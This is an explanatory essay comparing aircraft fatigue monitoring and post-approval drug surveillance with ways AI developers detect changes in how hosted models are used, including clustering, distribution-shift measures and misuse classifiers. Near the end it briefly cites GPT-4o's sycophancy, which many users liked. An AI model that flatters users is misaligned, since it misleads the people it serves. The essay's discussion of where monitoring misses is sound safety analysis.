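In 1978, Lockheed estimated for the Air Force how long the C-130A's centre wing would last. It expected 10% of centre wings to need major repair or replacement by 11,910 flight hours, and half by 19,384. The estimate was valid only if the aircraft's missions and how much it flew each year stayed the same.

The Walker aircraft had already passed the second figure when it left military ownership. The NTSB says the Air Force had refurbished the wings and centre section about 1,500 flight hours before retiring it, so the total hours may overstate how worn the structure was. The structure still failed within about 2,300 hours of civilian flying.

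The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required the tanker's operator, Hawkins and Powers, to follow the Air Force maintenance orders that were current in 1988. Those orders didn't include depot-level maintenance, the heaviest inspections and repairs, which the Air Force carried out under a separate programme. Hawkins and Powers based its own maintenance programme on these orders and didn't adjust it for firefighting. For its Privateer, it used military manuals from the 1950s.

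A Lockheed study concluded that a firefighting C-130A could need inspections up to 12 times as often as a typical military transport. Hawkins and Powers scheduled some of its detailed centre-wing inspections every 2,400 hours, and inspecting 12 times as often would mean every 200 hours. Hawkins and Powers had completed the Walker aircraft's last 2,400-hour wing inspection 1,446 flight hours before the crash.

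More frequent inspections alone might not have saved the aircraft. The crack began in rivet holes beneath a reinforcing plate, and neither the company's guide nor the Air Force's inspection manual specifically required checking those holes. Lockheed said X-rays could have detected the cracks with high confidence when they were about 1.3 to 1.9 cm long.

In 1985, Lockheed told operators of later C-130 models to remove similar plates nearby because the plates might concentrate stress. The instruction didn't cover the C-130A, which Lockheed no longer supported.

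Officials had recognised much of the danger years earlier. In 1991, inspectors from the Department of the Interior began to doubt that C-130A tankers were properly maintained. The Air Force agreed that civilian operators should carry out the Air Force's full maintenance programme. On 10 May 1993, the department banned C-130As from fires on its land, but it lifted the ban 18 days later after the FAA promised a plan of action. That August, the Forest Service and the operators objected to the cost of the extra maintenance.

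The FAA also objected on technical grounds, arguing in 1992 that one standard programme might reduce safety in some cases because operators flew in different conditions. That is a good reason to adapt inspections to each operator's flying, but Hawkins and Powers hadn't adapted its inspections to firefighting. The FAA issued new guidance in 1995, but according to the NTSB it had not required any additional maintenance or inspection programme by the time of the Walker crash.

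The 1994 accident could have settled the argument, but investigators first attributed it to a different cause. They changed their finding to fatigue only after a later review that included wreckage they hadn't originally recovered, according to AVweb's *NTSB Wants Enhanced Oversight Of Firefighting Aircraft*.

Other retired military aircraft had a similar problem. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) describes a T-34, a former military trainer, that lost a wing during a mock dogfight in April 1999, killing both people aboard. It had flown about 8,200 hours, roughly half of them for a company that sold such flights. Nobody had been required to test or analyse the T-34 for this use. The NTSB knew of only one other possible case of fatigue cracking in a T-34's wing structure, and that aircraft belonged to another company offering mock combat.

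### The B-47

The US Air Force had already lost aircraft after changing how it used them. The B-47, a jet bomber that first flew in 1947, was built to attack from high altitude. *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program* (Negaard, 1980) says the Air Force tested whether the bomber's structure could bear 150% of the largest load expected in service. The test didn't show that the structure could withstand thousands of smaller loads, and the Air Force hadn't set a limit on the bomber's flying hours.

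In the second half of 1957, crews began flying the B-47 regularly at low altitude, where the air is rougher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Reach of the Stratojet* (1997) describes a manoeuvre in which crews approached at low level, pulled up into a half loop and released a nuclear bomb on the way up.

Five B-47s broke up in the air between 13 March and 15 April 1958, after between about 1,130 and 2,420 hours of flight. Negaard attributes four of the losses to fatigue and one to a pilot who exceeded the aircraft's limits. (The magazine counts six crashes in the same weeks.)

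As well as flying lower, the B-47 had become heavier, with its maximum weight rising from about 57 to 94 tonnes. Its engines had also become more powerful, and crews were refuelling in the air more often. The case therefore combines usage drift with changes to the aircraft, and Negaard doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Engineers had known these changes would shorten the bomber's life, but not by how much. They found it hard to justify paying for a serious study of the loads while the aircraft kept flying satisfactorily.

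After the crashes, the Air Force banned low flying except for takeoff and landing, limited manoeuvres to 1.5 g, and began a $62 million repair programme to strengthen 1,622 B-47s. Engineers also put three aircraft through repeated loads based on the bomber's current missions. In August 1958, one test aircraft's fuselage failed at a point that nobody had considered critical. Five weeks later, inspectors found cracks in the same part of a B-47 in service, before it broke.

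That November, the Air Force formally established its Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, which made fatigue testing and the measurement of real loads a normal part of managing its aircraft.

The programme has also dealt with problems unrelated to a change in use. In December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing because of a manufacturing flaw that inspectors had missed, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*. The Air Force then adopted *damage-tolerant* design, in which engineers assume a part may already contain a crack and plan inspections to find it before it becomes dangerous.

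### Loads surveys

The *loads survey*, one of the programme's two main tools for tracking changes in use, checks whether a fleet still flies as its designers expected. Aircraft record measurements such as acceleration and strain, and engineers sort the flights by type of mission. They work out how often each size of load occurs and compare this with the frequencies they had assumed. If the two differ significantly, the engineers recalculate how fast cracks will grow and change the inspection plan for the whole fleet.

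AFGROW's *Loads/Environment Spectra Survey (L/ESS)* says that real use usually differs significantly from what designers expected. Air Force guidance recommends fitting instruments to every aircraft but using data from 10% to 20% of the fleet for the survey. *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, one edition of the programme's standard, requires the first survey to last at least three years. Managers must then consider each year whether the survey needs updating.

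A survey is reliable only if engineers already know the categories of flying and the monitored flights represent them. If five aircraft in a fleet of 200 start fighting fires, and engineers use data from 20 aircraft chosen at random, there is about a 59% chance that none of the five is monitored. A slow survey can also finish too late. The first B-47 breakups happened within a year of the change to regular low flying.

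The Forest Service eventually collected this kind of data for its tankers. After the 2002 accidents, it stopped hiring C-130As and Privateers and brought in Sandia National Laboratories to review its safety oversight. Sandia recommended in-depth inspections of 33 aircraft, and most of the inspections took place in 2003, according to US *Senate Hearing 108-1032*. Rokhsaz, Kliment and colleagues later worked out the load spectra of two types of tanker from 5,316 flight files (*Operational assessment of heavy air tankers*, 2014).

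Monitoring became part of the agency's contracts as well. AIN's *Forest Service Gets Latitude Supply Load Monitoring Systems* (2015) reports a four-year deal for equipment that can track up to 56 measurements on government and contractors' aircraft. *Consolidation and Analysis of Loading Data in Firefighting Operations*, an FAA report, warns that the cost of monitoring every tanker throughout its life could be prohibitive.

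Agencies can also assess an aircraft before putting it to a new use. NASA examined the structure and handling of the DC-10 and Boeing 747 as possible tankers, using simulators and, for the DC-10, flights that imitated firefighting.

### Tracking individual aircraft

A survey gives an average for a fleet, but two aircraft of the same age can have been used very differently. The Air Force's other tool, *individual aircraft tracking*, follows every flight of every airframe. According to AFGROW's *Individual Aircraft Tracking (IAT)*, engineers first choose what to record, such as acceleration or the crew's report of the mission. They then calculate how much each flight would lengthen a crack at a critical point and add up the growth. They compare the total with the growth they had planned for and work out when the next inspection is due.

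Suppose the plan calls for an inspection after 4,000 hours of average use. One aircraft has flown only 2,000 hours, but its calculated crack has reached the length predicted for 3,000. It has used up 3,000 *equivalent flight hours* and has 1,000 left. If it keeps flying this hard, each real hour will use up 1.5 equivalent hours, and its inspection is due in about 670 hours instead of 2,000.

Tracking can also help managers decide where to send aircraft. *Fleet Management Decision Making With Individual Aircraft Tracking Data* (Newcamp, Verhagen and Curran, 2017) describes how the Air Force manages the C-17, a large transport. Data showed that fatigue damage built up much faster at Altus, the base where crews train, than at other bases. In 2013, the fleet's manager began moving some of the most heavily used C-17s away from Altus so that none would exceed the certified life of a critical part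 of its centre wing. If training continues as before, the moves spread the damage more evenly across the fleet without reducing the total.

The researchers also found large differences between bases for the A-10 attack aircraft. In 2011, aircraft at one base accumulated more than three and a half times as much total severity, their measure of wear, as those at another. Over 13 years the differences mostly averaged out, because missions at each base kept changing. A manager who looked only at the 13-year average would have missed how much faster some aircraft wore out in 2011.

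Tracking every aircraft can still miss a change in how severely they are used if the method leaves out relevant loads, as the Air Force's did for one version of the F-16 fighter. *Advanced aircraft service life monitoring method via flight-by-flight load spectra*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, examined that method. Because the flight recorder had limited memory, engineers tracked fatigue using only vertical loads. The thesis found that the resulting index didn't properly reflect changes in how severely pilots were using the aircraft. Calculating the loads flight by flight, with data from the crash recorder, agreed better with fatigue tests.

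### Which parts AI lacks

Engineers know roughly how much damage a load of each size does to a wing. Once they have measured the loads in firefighting, they can add up the damage with Miner's rule and estimate how long a wing will last, without waiting for one to break. AI developers lack this most important part of the system. They don't understand how language models cause harm well enough to predict it in a new use, so they still have to test each one.

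Developers can partly measure the load on a model. The company that hosts it can sample conversations and estimate its usage mix, much as a loads survey does for a fleet of aircraft. These estimates are less direct than an accelerometer's measurement of the physical force on a wing, because they rely on a classifier to infer the type of each conversation. Counting conversations about loneliness also doesn't measure how much each one adds to someone's dependence on a chatbot, and no standard unit exists for that.

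Every Air Force airframe also has an owner who can look up its history, order an inspection or ground it. That arrangement broke down when the C-130As left military service. The NTSB found that Hawkins and Powers lacked the engineering expertise to work out how firefighting was affecting its aircraft, and that the military had no incentive to pass on new safety information. The NTSB asked the FAA to collect this information and send it to later owners.

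The developer of a hosted model is an owner of this kind. Open-weight models are closer to the surplus C-130As, because a company that runs its own copy may have neither the developer's test data nor the staff to repeat the tests.

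## Drugs prescribed beyond their approval

Doctors also use approved products in ways that nobody tested. In the 1990s, American doctors began prescribing the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them only separately. The combination, known as *fen-phen*, was already very popular when doctors noticed that some patients taking it had leaking heart valves.

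### Fen-phen

The FDA approved phentermine in 1959, for short-term weight loss, and fenfluramine in 1973. Samanta (2022), in *Fenfluramine*, explains that fenfluramine never caught on by itself because it caused nausea and anxiety. In the 1990s, doctors added phentermine to make the treatment stronger and easier to tolerate. Chamay, Chekhava and colleagues (2026), in *Phentermine-Induced Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, put the number of prescriptions at more than 18 million by 1996. (Samanta gives 18 million as the figure for Europe in 1996 alone, so it isn't clear which prescriptions the number covers.)

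There had been earlier warnings about a different illness, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. In 1981, doctors reported two cases among people taking fenfluramine. A 1996 study compared 95 patients with this rare disease to 355 healthy people. The patients had 23 times the odds of having taken appetite suppressants for three months. That year, the FDA approved dexfenfluramine, a more potent form of fenfluramine, and doctors wrote 1.2 million prescriptions for it in five months.

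The valve damage became known in 1997, when doctors at the Mayo Clinic described 24 women with leaking heart valves and no history of heart disease. They had taken fen-phen for 11 months on average, and five needed a valve replaced. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon received more than 100 reports of similar cases. Of those patients, 27 needed new valves and three died despite surgery. Fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine left the US market that September, but phentermine is still sold.

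### Why the approval trials missed the damage

The trials behind fenfluramine's approval in 1973 couldn't have tested its combination with phentermine, which doctors adopted two decades later. But fenfluramine itself, rather than the combination, probably damaged patients' heart valves. Researchers later traced the damage to a serotonin receptor that fenfluramine stimulates, and other drugs that stimulate it have also damaged valves. Phentermine may have mattered mainly because it made fenfluramine, which few people could tolerate alone, easy enough to take that many people stayed on it for months.

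Longer treatment was associated with a higher risk of heart valve leaks. Dahl, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, scanned the hearts of 5,743 people in Utah who had taken fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine. About 18% had a leak that met the FDA's definition of significant. Each extra three months of use raised the odds of a leaking aortic valve by about 32%, so a year's use carried roughly 2.3 times the odds of three months' use. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have had leaks anyway, but that doesn't easily explain why leaks were more common among people who had taken the drugs for longer.

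If the Utah figures are even roughly right, the damage was common enough for a fairly small trial to detect, provided the trial lasted long enough and included heart scans. Among the Utah patients, symptoms such as breathlessness and chest pain were not linked to how badly the valves leaked, so researchers who relied on participants to report symptoms could have missed the problem entirely.

Rare harms are harder to find because detecting them requires much larger trials. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the last round of trials before approval involves up to 3,000 volunteers. A trial of that size, like a small pilot of an AI model, will probably miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000. Even if a case occurred during the trial, researchers would struggle to tell whether the drug had caused it.

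### A slower discovery in France

Benfluorex, a drug derived from fenfluramine, went on sale in 1976 for overweight people with diabetes and for people with abnormal blood fats. It stayed on the market after fenfluramine was withdrawn, and about 300,000 people in France took it each year. Yet only two published reports, from 2003 and 2006, had linked it to heart valve disease before a group of doctors in Brest began investigating.

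Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010), in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, reviewed the records of 682 hospital patients with leaking mitral valves. They found 27 whose leaks had no known cause and matched each with two patients whose leaks had a known cause. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient belonged to then asked patients and their doctors about past drug use.

| | Took benfluorex | Did not |
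|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leak | 19 | 8 |
| Explained leak | 3 | 51 |

The odds of having taken benfluorex were about 40 times as high among patients with unexplained leaks as in the comparison group ((19 × 51) / (8 × 3)). Adjusting for weight, diabetes and use of dexfenfluramine lowered the ratio to about 17. With so few patients, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 83, but even 3.5 is a large effect. All three patients in the comparison group who had taken benfluorex started it after their diagnosis. France withdrew benfluorex in November 2009, 12 years after fenfluramine left the US market.

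### What doctors and companies may do

*Off-label use* means prescribing a drug outside the terms of its approval. *Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021) lists the common forms, which include prescribing for a different illness, dose, age group or way of taking the drug. Doctors in the United States and Europe may prescribe off-label on their own responsibility, and the FDA expects them to learn about the product first. Companies, however, can't freely promote a use that the FDA hasn't approved. Approval gives the FDA control over how a company markets a drug to both the public and doctors, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

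Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe a drug beyond its approval. Companies seldom run trials in children or pregnant women, and a rare disease may have too few patients for a company to recover the cost of a trial. Some studies that Rusz and colleagues reviewed found that about half of cancer treatment and about half of prescriptions for children were off-label.

Fenfluramine later proved useful for epilepsy. Belgian doctors had found that it helped some children with severe forms of the illness, and a 2002 government decree let them keep using it. Their results led to randomised trials. In one, 119 young people with Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy, received fenfluramine or a placebo. The higher dose reduced monthly convulsive seizures by 62% relative to the placebo. The FDA approved this use in 2020.

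The epilepsy trials capped the dose at 26 mg a day, but the women in the Mayo Clinic report had typically taken 40 to 60 mg. Three of ten long-term Belgian patients had slightly thickened heart valves, though none had developed a valve that worked badly. Ten patients are too few to show that the drug is safe for the heart, but a risk that is unacceptable in a diet pill may be worth taking to prevent dangerous seizures.

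### Evidence from Quebec

Tewodros Eguale and colleagues at McGill University measured how off-label use affects safety across many drugs. They followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They found 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of approved use and 19.7 for off-label use, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*. (Ten thousand person-months could be 1,000 people taking a drug for ten months each.) The rate was 21.7 for off-label uses that lacked strong scientific evidence.

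The overall rate was 13.2. The formula for a system's overall failure rate then implies that off-label use accounted for roughly a tenth of the time patients spent on these drugs and about a seventh of the adverse events.

After adjusting for differences between patients, Eguale and colleagues found that off-label use carried 1.44 times the risk of approved use. Off-label use backed by strong evidence carried 1.10 times the risk of approved use, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 0.88 to 1.38, so a moderate increase in risk is still possible. Still, the results suggest that the evidence for a use matters more than whether a regulator has approved it.

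Some of the extra risk may come from the patients. Tobias Dreischulte, a research pharmacist in Scotland, told the journal that people who receive drugs off-label are probably more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why the original trials excluded them. The researchers' adjustments may not have fully accounted for this difference in vulnerability.

The study was possible only because doctors had recorded the reason for each prescription in patients' electronic records. The same pill at the same dose can be approved for one patient's condition and off-label for another's, so a list of drugs and doses couldn't have identified the off-label prescriptions. Robyn Tamblyn, the study's senior author, wants future health records to make this kind of monitoring routine, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*.

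### How regulators look for harm after approval

The simplest form of post-market monitoring relies on *spontaneous reports*. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm can report it to the regulator. Drug companies in the United States must pass on reports of serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days.

Analysts then search the reports for unusual patterns. In *disproportionality analysis*, they check whether a particular harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others. Take these invented figures:

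| | Reports of valve disease | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Valve disease accounts for 2% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of the rest, so

reporting ratio = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 100,000) = 4

A ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that drug X makes valve disease four times as likely. If a news story about nausea prompted another 1,000 reports about drug X, none of them about valves, the ratio would fall to 2, although the drug would be as dangerous as before. The Brest table looks similar but is much stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the patients first and then found out what each had taken.

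Like AI developers' threat reports, spontaneous reports lack a denominator, because they don't show how many people took the drug. They also miss some cases, because a doctor has to suspect the drug before reporting it, and leaking heart valves have many ordinary causes. That may help explain why so few reports about benfluorex appeared while hundreds of thousands of people were taking it.

Reports may also leave out why the patient was taking the drug, which can hide a dangerous new use. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 1,000 people who take it for its approved purpose and 10 in 1,000 who take it off-label. If 5% of users are off-label, the overall rate is 1.45 in 1,000. Someone who saw only the overall rate might notice a modest increase, but not that off-label users faced ten times the risk.

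Large collections of health records can solve some of these problems. The FDA's Sentinel system monitors approved products for harm using existing electronic health databases. Analysts can count everyone who started a drug, find similar patients who started a different one, and compare how often each group developed a particular illness. This supplies the missing denominator, and nobody has to suspect the drug beforehand. But a leaking heart valve won't appear in the records until someone scans the patient's heart. An insurance record may also list a patient's drugs and illnesses without saying which drug was for which illness.

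When records aren't enough, the FDA can require a company to run a new study after approval. The study's researchers can decide in advance what to measure, including damage that causes no symptoms. These studies can be difficult to carry out because doctors and patients have little incentive to take part, according to a 2015 government report cited by the AI Now Institute. The FDA also has less leverage over a company once the product is on sale.

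### Whether AI should have a similar system

As in the AI cases, use of fen-phen grew much faster than the evidence about it. Several groups have asked whether AI should therefore have a regulator like the FDA.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, largely favours the idea. Drawing on 20 expert interviews, it recommends that regulators approve the most capable general-purpose models before release and check them again when companies build high-risk applications on them. Developers would also have to report incidents and withdraw harmful models. Since nobody yet knows which safety tests would be sufficient, regulators could begin by requiring openness and exploratory tests, then set firmer standards as they learn more.

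The AI Now Institute, which held a workshop on the same question, is more doubtful about approving the underlying model. Like Khlaaf, it would rather assess specific applications, where testers know what the product is supposed to do.

The history of off-label use gives some support to both views. Even a drug with one approved purpose can cause harm that its trials didn't reveal, so approving a general-purpose model could never be enough by itself. But approval forces companies to collect evidence they might otherwise not, and later researchers can compare new uses against that evidence.

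Opponents worry more about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an advocacy essay, argues that slow approval of heart drugs called beta blockers led to thousands of deaths. It also says that AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop. This is a serious objection to long trials before every release, but a weaker one to monitoring after release. In medicine, off-label prescribing already reduces the delay, because doctors don't have to wait for a separate approval of each new use.

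Eguale and colleagues could compare approved and off-label uses because regulators had specified each drug's approved uses. General-purpose AI models have no such list of approved uses, apart from products that fall under medical-device law. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators approve an identifiable molecule and usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. With advanced AI, they see much deeper uncertainty about both the product and its harms.

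AI systems also usually have no equivalent of a prescriber. A doctor has a professional duty to the patient, can refuse a request, and may notice the same problem in several people, as the doctors at the Mayo Clinic did. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about medication decides alone whether this is a sensible use, and sees only their own conversations. A hospital or law firm can make staff responsible for how it uses AI, which gives them part of the doctor's role, but most people who use a chatbot at home have nobody to do this.

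A drug also stays the same while researchers study it. Fenfluramine was the same molecule in 1997 as in 1973, so every patient's experience added to the evidence about a single product. Many AI models are replaced within a year or two, and a harm that took as long to emerge as the one from benfluorex would appear only after dozens of versions had been replaced. Data from an old model may still be relevant to its successor, but developers have to show that the two are similar enough.

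A developer that hosts its model has one advantage over drug regulators, because it can often see from a conversation why someone is using the model, while many health records omit the reason for a prescription. But health records can show that a patient later needed heart surgery, whereas a chatbot transcript usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice did harm. To study the safety of a new use as Eguale and colleagues did, a developer would need to link the reason for each use to its outcome, perhaps by following up with users who had agreed to take part.

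If a developer published a list of tested uses alongside its safety figure, the list could also work like a drug label. A French scheme for drugs could be a model for handling uses that aren't on the list. Rusz and colleagues describe how France's drug regulator can issue a temporary recommendation for an unapproved use when patients have no suitable alternative. The company must hand over what it knows about that use, and doctors follow a protocol for monitoring it. An AI developer could similarly allow a promising new use while collecting evidence about it, and restrict the use if the evidence was unfavorable.

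## Detecting a change in use

A list of tested uses helps only if the developer notices when people start using the system for something that isn't on the list. A developer that hosts its model can look for such changes in several ways, and each misses changes that another could detect.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Known uses growing or shrinking | New uses, which end up in old categories |
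| Open clustering | New uses, once they are common enough | Rare uses and small changes in share |
| Statistical distance | Broad changes in what people type | Which use changed, and whether it matters |
| Misuse classifiers | Known kinds of misuse growing or shrinking | New kinds of misuse and harmless new uses |
| User and incident reports | Harm that happens outside the conversation | Harm that users enjoy or don't recognise |

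### Fixed categories

Staff first write a fixed list of uses, such as coding, translation and relationship advice. A language model then assigns each conversation in a sample to one of these categories, and staff compare the categories' shares from month to month. Anthropic's Economic Index uses this method to match conversations to occupational tasks. The shares are the values of w in the formula for the overall failure rate, and they are comparable over time as long as the list and the classifier stay the same.

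If a classifier's list of categories has no place for a new use, the classifier will put that use in an old category. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model having to answer a question that doesn't apply. Asked for each user's attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down.

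Anthropic recommends letting a classifier give an answer such as "n/a" when a conversation fits none of the listed uses. If the share of these answers rises, say from 2% to 5%, staff know that people are doing something the list doesn't cover, and they can look at those conversations separately. This won't catch a new use that resembles an old one. For example, if someone has Claude Code sort their holiday photos, the classifier may well record the conversation as script-writing.

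### Open clustering

Open clustering does not need a list of categories made in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. A second model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves the centres, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

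Claude then writes a title and summary for each cluster. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes any summary that still contains private information. Finally, the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that staff can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort common topics, but weaker evidence that it would pick out a rare new one.

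Clustering can also reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff used the cluster to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam.

Clusters are a poor way to measure growth. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, so a cluster that first appears in June may describe something people were already doing in May. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A developer could mistake this harsher wording for a new harm.

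Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains. When clustering reveals an unfamiliar use, a developer could also write a classifier for it. If the developer still has conversations from earlier months, running the classifier on them would show whether the use is new.

### How long a new use can stay hidden

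Clustering can't reveal a new use until enough people have taken it up. Suppose a model handles 100 million requests a month, the developer clusters a random 10,000 of them, and a cluster needs 20 members to appear in the results. If a new use starts at 0.01% of requests and doubles its share every month, it will probably take about five months to appear, and by then it will account for about 320,000 requests a month.

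| Month | Share of requests | Requests of the new kind | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 20,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 40,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 80,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 160,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.32% | 320,000 | 32 |

The developer should expect to see the new use in the sixth month, after 310,000 such requests in the first five. There is about a 19% chance that the fifth month's sample will contain 20 examples, which would let the developer see the use a month sooner.

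For a use that doubles monthly, the expected number reaches the minimum in month

m = 1 + log₂(k / (s × f))

where k is the minimum cluster size, s is the sample size and f is the starting share. Here m is 5.3, so the use appears in month six. Doubling the sample brings detection forward by a month, and doubling the minimum delays it by a month.

A larger sample of ordinary chats is cheap to process. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. With a sample that size, the expected number would reach 20 in the second month. Long agent sessions would cost more to process because they contain far more text.

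The developer can also sample where new uses are most likely. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. Suppose that the new use in the example above occurs only in agent sessions, and that these make up 5% of requests. A sample of 10,000 agent sessions would then contain about 20 examples of the new use in the first month.

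Detection could easily be slower in practice. K-means may scatter the 20 examples across several clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can group rare topics badly. Someone also has to recognise the new cluster among thousands of others. A use that stays rare may never appear as a cluster, however dangerous it is, and the researchers say that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

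### The distance between old and new prompts

A developer can also compare this month's prompts with last year's without sorting them by use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) takes this approach with a framework called LENS. It uses prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data.

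Their main measure of distance, MAUVE, also starts with embeddings. It uses them to group similar prompts into cells, then records the share of old prompts and the share of new prompts in each cell. It then compares both sets with a series of blends of the two, from mostly old to mostly new, and combines the differences into one score. A score of 1 means the two sets look the same, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Pairs of random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average, so a score slightly below 1 may be due to chance.

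Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether these differences affect how well a model performs. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. They then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on data that better matched the test prompts. For example, they might train one model on data from months 0 to 3 and another on data from months 0 to 7, then test both on prompts from month 7. Other comparisons involved users in different places, or groups who differed in when they joined and how often they sent prompts. The comparisons covered 192 settings, and GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of answers for each base model in each setting.

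| What differed | Settings | Average MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

The study's main result is an average loss rate of 73%, but about four fifths of those losses come from the group and location settings. Time had a much smaller effect. Excluding ties, models trained on older data lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

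The distance between two sets of prompts is also a poor guide to how much performance suffers. Prompts from different user groups differed less than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between groups was about twice as high. Prompts from different periods had an average distance score of 0.54, with 44% of comparisons lost. Prompts from Tokyo and California had the same score, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts.

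The score is more informative when the comparisons are of the same kind. The distance and the loss rate both tended to rise as the time between training and testing grew. The Tokyo model's 77% was also better than the average for location.

Differences in the training sets probably explain some of the contrast between time and user group. The training sets for different periods overlap. In the example above, about half of the rival's data comes from months 0 to 3, which the older model also learned from, and only about an eighth comes from month 7. In the user-group settings, all of the rival's data comes from the group being tested and none of the other model's does. The two models are therefore much more similar in the time settings. The amount of data doesn't explain the contrast, because each model and its rival had the same number of examples (10,000 in the time and group settings and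 5,000 in the location settings).

Better training data in one group can't explain the 87%, because each group supplied both training data and test prompts, so an advantage in one direction would have become a disadvantage in the other. Repeated prompts may explain part of it. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but found that heavy users often send variations of the same template, so a competing model from the same group may have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. For example, two of the Pennsylvania prompts they print ask for scripts about American college sports, and may come from the same user.

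The study measured how well models followed instructions, not how safe they were. Its base models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large general-purpose model might perform better with unfamiliar users.

The result also depends on the measure used. The user groups differed slightly less than random samples did when compared by *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A distance calculated from a small sample will also miss a small new use. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts. In the detection example, a sample that size would contain only about three prompts from the new use in month six.

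Distance is therefore best used as a quick first check. A developer could measure how much the distance normally varies from week to week, then investigate when it moves well outside that range. The developer would still have to read or cluster the prompts to find out what had changed, and test the model to find out whether the change did any harm.

### Misuse classifiers and reports

To build a misuse classifier, staff define a kind of misuse and collect examples of it. They train or instruct a model to score each conversation, and choose the score at which a conversation is flagged. Depending on the system, a flag may block the reply or send the conversation to a reviewer. Because a classifier can check every conversation instead of a sample, it can catch rare misuse that clustering would miss, provided staff have defined that kind of misuse.

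A change in use can make a classifier less accurate. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing extreme sexual and violent novels, and only 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If 1,000 conversations moved from the first cluster to the second, flags would fall from about 600 to 310, and a manager watching the total could conclude that misuse had halved.

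The classifiers also raised false alarms over job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If more people used Claude for job hunting, the number of flags could rise with no increase in misuse.

Reports from users can reveal harms that nobody has defined, including those that happen after a conversation ends. But the user has to recognise the problem and report it, and staff have to connect that report with similar ones. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST in 2025 expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and the replies to come mainly from unhappy users. Such replies would have been little help in detecting GPT-4o's sycophancy, because many users liked the model.

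Reports of serious incidents have other gaps. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and some didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. As in disproportionality analysis of drug reports, publicity can change the number of incident reports even when the danger hasn't changed.

### When the method has to change

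A developer may have to change how it measures use because people have changed how they use the product. Anthropic did so for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, because chat transcripts no longer captured long agent tasks well. It added a classifier that sorts the main output of each conversation into more than 30 categories, such as an explanation, a report or an app. It also began reporting chat and Cowork together as "Claude conversations", with some results given separately for each.

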